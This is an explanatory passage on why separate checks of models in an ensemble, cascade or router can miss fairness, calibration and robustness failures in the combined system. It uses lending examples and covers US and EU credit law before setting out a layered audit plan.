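Equal approval rates can also disappear when the bank combines decisions. Suppose two models each approve 50 of the 100 applicants in each group, and the bank lends only if both approve. In group A, the models approve the same 50 people, who all get loans. In group B, the second model approves the 50 people that the first rejected, so nobody gets a loan. If one approval is enough, the bank lends to 50 people in group A and all 100 in group B.

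When two models approve shares p and q of a group of applicants, the share that both approve can be anywhere from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q). If each model approves 90%, both approve between 80% and 90%, so testing them separately is quite informative. If each approves half, the overlap can be anywhere from zero to 50%, so an auditor has to run both models on the same applicants to measure it.

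### Fair parts in an unfair system

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, study this problem mainly for individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p(u) is the chance that person u gets the good outcome, and D(u, v) measures, from 0 to 1, how much u and v differ in ways that matter to the task. Choosing D is the hard part in practice.

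If two applicants have D = 0.1, and each of two lenders gives one a 0.1 chance of a loan and the other a 0.2 chance, both lenders are fair by this definition. But the applicants' chances of getting at least one loan are 0.19 and 0.36, and the gap of 0.17 exceeds D. If their chances at each lender were 0.5 and 0.6, the gap would be only 0.09. Dwork and Ilvento prove that adding another fair lender always preserves fairness if everyone already has at least an even chance of a loan and the new lender also gives everyone at least an even chance.

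Group averages can mislead in the other direction. In one of their examples, everyone in group B has a 0.75 chance of success, while half of group A have a 0.5 chance and half are certain to succeed. Both groups average 0.75 for one application, but after two, 93.75% of group B and 87.5% of group A have succeeded at least once. The groups would now fail a test for equal averages, although the gap between any two people with different chances has shrunk.

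Competition between systems causes a more serious failure. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to show each of them its advert with probability 0.8. A seller of household goods bids for the first person half the time and never bids for the second, and it outbids the employer whenever it bids. The job advert then reaches the first person with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.8, even if both advertisers are fair for their own purposes. An employer that notices it is reaching too few women might bid more for all women. That could balance the total numbers of men and women who see the advert, while new mothers, whom the seller values most, still don't see it.

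Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to pick an advertiser at random before looking at the person, and let only that advertiser decide. This preserves fairness, but people see fewer adverts. A model router could work the same way. If every applicant has the same chance πₖ of going to model k, the gap between applicants u and v is at most Σₖ πₖ D(u, v) = D(u, v), so the system is as fair as its models. But the router then couldn't send difficult cases to the best model, which is often the reason for having a router.

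### When averaging breaks calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome happens, so that 25% of the loan applicants who score 0.25 repay. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example in which the average of two calibrated scores is miscalibrated. In the loan version below, each row covers a quarter of the applicants.

| First score | Second score | Average | Share who repay |
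|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |

Among applicants whose first score is 0.25, half belong to the top row and half to the next, so 25% repay. The same check works for the other values and for the second score. But nobody with an average of 0.25 repays, and everybody with an average of 0.75 does. The average is too close to 0.5 because each score contains information that the other lacks, and two low scores together are stronger evidence than either one alone.

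This problem is general. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Hora with proving in 2004 that a weighted average of two different calibrated forecasts of a quantity is never calibrated. One remedy is to adjust the average with a curve that makes it more extreme, which in the example would turn 0.25 into 0 and 0.75 into 1. But *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) points out that a curve fitted once corrects only the average error over the sample, and can fail when the weights shift. In a gated system the weights differ for every applicant, so one curve may not work for all of them.

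The effect can be small on real data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado averaged the predictions of a logistic regression and a random forest on German credit records. The average's miscalibration was 0.013 on their scale, between the regression's 0.012 and the forest's 0.014. Recalibrating the average raised its log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, from 0.52 to 0.75. A bank that recalibrates an average therefore has to test the recalibrated version on new cases too.

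### Who gains from an ensemble

An ensemble can be more accurate than its members and still widen the gap between groups. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained networks to judge from photos whether people were 40 or older. Averaging ten networks raised accuracy from 79.4% to 81.6%, but the gap between the shares of men and women classed as 40 or older also rose, from 17.3 to 19.4 percentage points. Predictions improved for both sexes, but averaging removed different errors for men than for women.

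They attribute the effect to disagreement, since averaging can help more on a group where the members disagree more. To test this, they trained networks to tell shirts from T-shirts. Each input in one group paired photos of two different garments of the same type, while each input in the other showed one photo twice. The networks disagreed more about the first group because they could rely on either photo. Averaging raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but the gap between the groups in the share of shirts correctly identified grew from 8.0 to 13.3 points.

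The effect doesn't always appear, and it isn't always harmful when it does. On the main set of faces, fairness measures changed significantly in four of six combinations of task and group, and some improved. On chest X-rays, every change was below one percentage point.

The remedy that worked best was setting a separate decision threshold for each group. When the networks classified people's gender, this cut the gap between older and younger people from 14.2 to 5.5 points and lowered accuracy only from 91.3% to 91.1%. On photos from another source, the gap fell only from 18.1 to 11.7 points, so the thresholds also need testing where the system will be used. A US lender probably couldn't set different thresholds by race or sex, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars it from treating applicants differently on those grounds.

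These ensembles were better calibrated than their members. Single neural networks are often overconfident, and averaging can partly correct this by making their predictions less extreme. The credit scores above had no overconfidence to correct, because they were already calibrated before being combined.

### Trees that an auditor can check separately

An engineer can also design the parts so that checks on them hold for the whole. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues did this for robustness in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023). Robustness here means that the model gives the right answer and that no change to the input up to a size k alters it. A program can check this quickly for one tree by listing every leaf that such a change could reach, but the problem is NP-complete for a vote of trees.

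Their example shows why the trees' separate results don't determine the ensemble's result. Three trees vote on a case whose main feature has the value 11, and an attacker can change that value by up to 2. Tree 1 changes its vote if the value drops to 10, and Tree 2 changes its vote if the value rises above 12. Tree 3 splits at 17, which the attacker can't reach. Two of the three trees fail the test, but the ensemble passes because no single value can change both votes. An auditor who tested the trees separately would have wrongly concluded that the ensemble was vulnerable.

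Calzavara and colleagues avoid such conflicts by requiring that thresholds on the same feature in different trees be more than 2k apart. No allowed change to a feature can then cross thresholds in two trees, so attacks on different trees never interfere. For each tree, the program finds the smallest change that would flip its vote. It then takes the smallest of these changes until they flip a majority, and checks whether together they stay within the limit. It adds the changes up if the limit applies to the total, and considers only the largest if the limit applies to each feature separately.

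They checked an ensemble of 101 such trees on a test set of handwritten digits in 129 seconds. A leading program for ordinary forests took 22,220 seconds on a forest of the same size, even with a limit of two minutes per case, and left 168 cases unresolved. The restricted trees were just as accurate and more robust, at 94% compared with roughly 67%.

The loss of accuracy varied a lot between tasks. In most comparisons, it was no more than 3 points. But with 101 trees and the largest changes tested, accuracy fell from 98% to 88% for detecting malware and from 94% to 85% for detecting spam. The spam filter's robustness rose by only one point, so its owner would gain little except the ability to check it.

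The restriction could be severe for a lender. If the lender wants decisions to withstand errors of 2,000 in reported income, income thresholds in different trees must be more than 4,000 apart. A hundred trees that each split on income would need thresholds spread over more than 396,000, so most trees could not use income. The original method also covers only majority votes, though *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees.

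### What separate tests miss in a routed system

Routing can invalidate a guarantee even when every model's own guarantee is correct. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines cascades, which try models in a fixed order. Each model has a program that can certify that no small change to an input would alter the model's answer. The cascade returns the answer of the first model with a certificate for the input, and treats that certificate as a guarantee for the whole cascade.

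Suppose Model 1 refuses an applicant but has no certificate for that answer, while Model 2 approves the applicant with a certificate. The cascade reports a certified approval. For an applicant with a slightly lower income, Model 1 still refuses, but now with a certificate, so the cascade refuses. Neither model changed its answer. The lower income changed only which model the cascade used, and the certificates don't cover that choice.

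Mangal and colleagues found the same failure in real image classifiers. They also proved that voting avoids it when a majority of the members have certificates for the same answer. None of those votes can change, so the result can't either.

Fairness can fail in a similar way. If one model approves 60% of each group and another approves 40% of each, both pass a test of equal approval rates. But if a router sends group A to the first model and group B to the second, the system approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so it fails the test.

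A router's mistakes also affect accuracy. Suppose 10% of requests are hard. A small model makes errors on 1% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones, and a large model makes errors on 4% of hard ones. If the router sends every hard request to the large model and the rest to the small one, the system's error rate is 1.3%. If it mistakes half of the hard requests for easy ones, the rate rises to 2.1%. The rate is 2.9% for customers whose hard requests always look easy to the router, perhaps because these customers write in short sentences. Testing each model separately would give the same results in all three cases.

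Testing each model alone can also miss errors that arise when models switch partway through a conversation. The model that takes over works from text that another model wrote, including any mistakes. If the first model wrongly told an applicant that savings don't count, the next may continue on that assumption, even though it would have answered correctly in a new conversation. If any of three models can write each of five replies, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of models, and testing each model alone covers only three of them.

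A safeguard in a mixture-of-experts model may depend on a few of the experts, so developers need to test the safeguard on the complete model.

### What the law covers

US law on credit refusals applies to the decision, and so in effect to the whole system. The current rules, in eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, require a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Failing to reach a qualifying score doesn't count as a reason. Federal Reserve commentary applies the rules to every method of evaluating credit, whether by a person or a scoring system. An explanation of one model in a combined system is therefore not enough unless it also explains the refusal.

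The official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) does refer to components in one case. If a lender uses both a scoring system and human judgement, its reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed. For scoring systems, the lender may base its reasons on a comparison with all applicants or with those who only just passed. As the earlier example of an income of 40,000 showed, the same fact can be a strength compared with one group and a weakness compared with another, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully give different reasons.

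Guidance on model risk applies to individual models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaces a 2011 framework and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance describes what supervisors expect but doesn't create legal duties.

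The guidance also leaves out a large part of the systems discussed here. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. If a bank uses a language model to read loan files and feeds its output into a stack of boosted trees, the guidance therefore covers only the trees. Even where the guidance applies, a bank that lists each member of a stack as a separate model could validate them all without ever testing the combination.

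The EU's AI Act places duties at several levels. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but this duty doesn't include naming the model that answered. The Act treats scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the provider must test the whole system and supply instructions that help the lender interpret its output. Suppliers of components must give the provider the information it needs to comply. Rejected applicants can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

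These high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest, so an applicant refused in December 2026 may not yet be able to rely on them. EU data protection law already applies to some components. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company that sells one input to a bank's system may therefore owe duties directly to the applicant.

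### An audit in layers

None of these rules gives a bank a complete test plan for a combined system. A sound audit would cover at least the following levels.

| Level | What to test | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | Accuracy, calibration and approval rates by group, on the kinds of cases it will receive | A weak or biased model |
| Models together | All the models' outputs for the same applicants | Shared errors, and approvals that overlap more in one group than in another |
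| Weights, gate or router | How often each group goes to each model, and pairs of files on either side of a routing limit | Unequal routing and sudden changes in the decision |
| Final decision | Accuracy, calibration and approval rates again, plus the reasons given to applicants | Problems that appear only in combination |
| Whole conversation | Handovers between models, including ones that follow a mistake | Errors that one model passes to the next |

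The auditor should start with the final decision, because that is what affects applicants and what the law on refusals covers. Testing the parts then helps find the cause of a failure. To check the stated reasons, the auditor can change the facts given in them and rerun the whole system.

A random sample of cases may include few or no cases from a model that the router rarely uses. If only 1% of applicants go to Model C, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. An auditor should instead draw a fixed number of cases from each route and weight each route's results by how often the system uses that route. If 300 randomly chosen cases from one route contain no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate on that route is below about 1%.

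The bank also has to repeat some tests even when no model has changed. If it raises the router's income limit from 40,000 to 45,000, every test of an individual model gives the same result as before, but applicants who earn 42,000 now get their decision from a different model.
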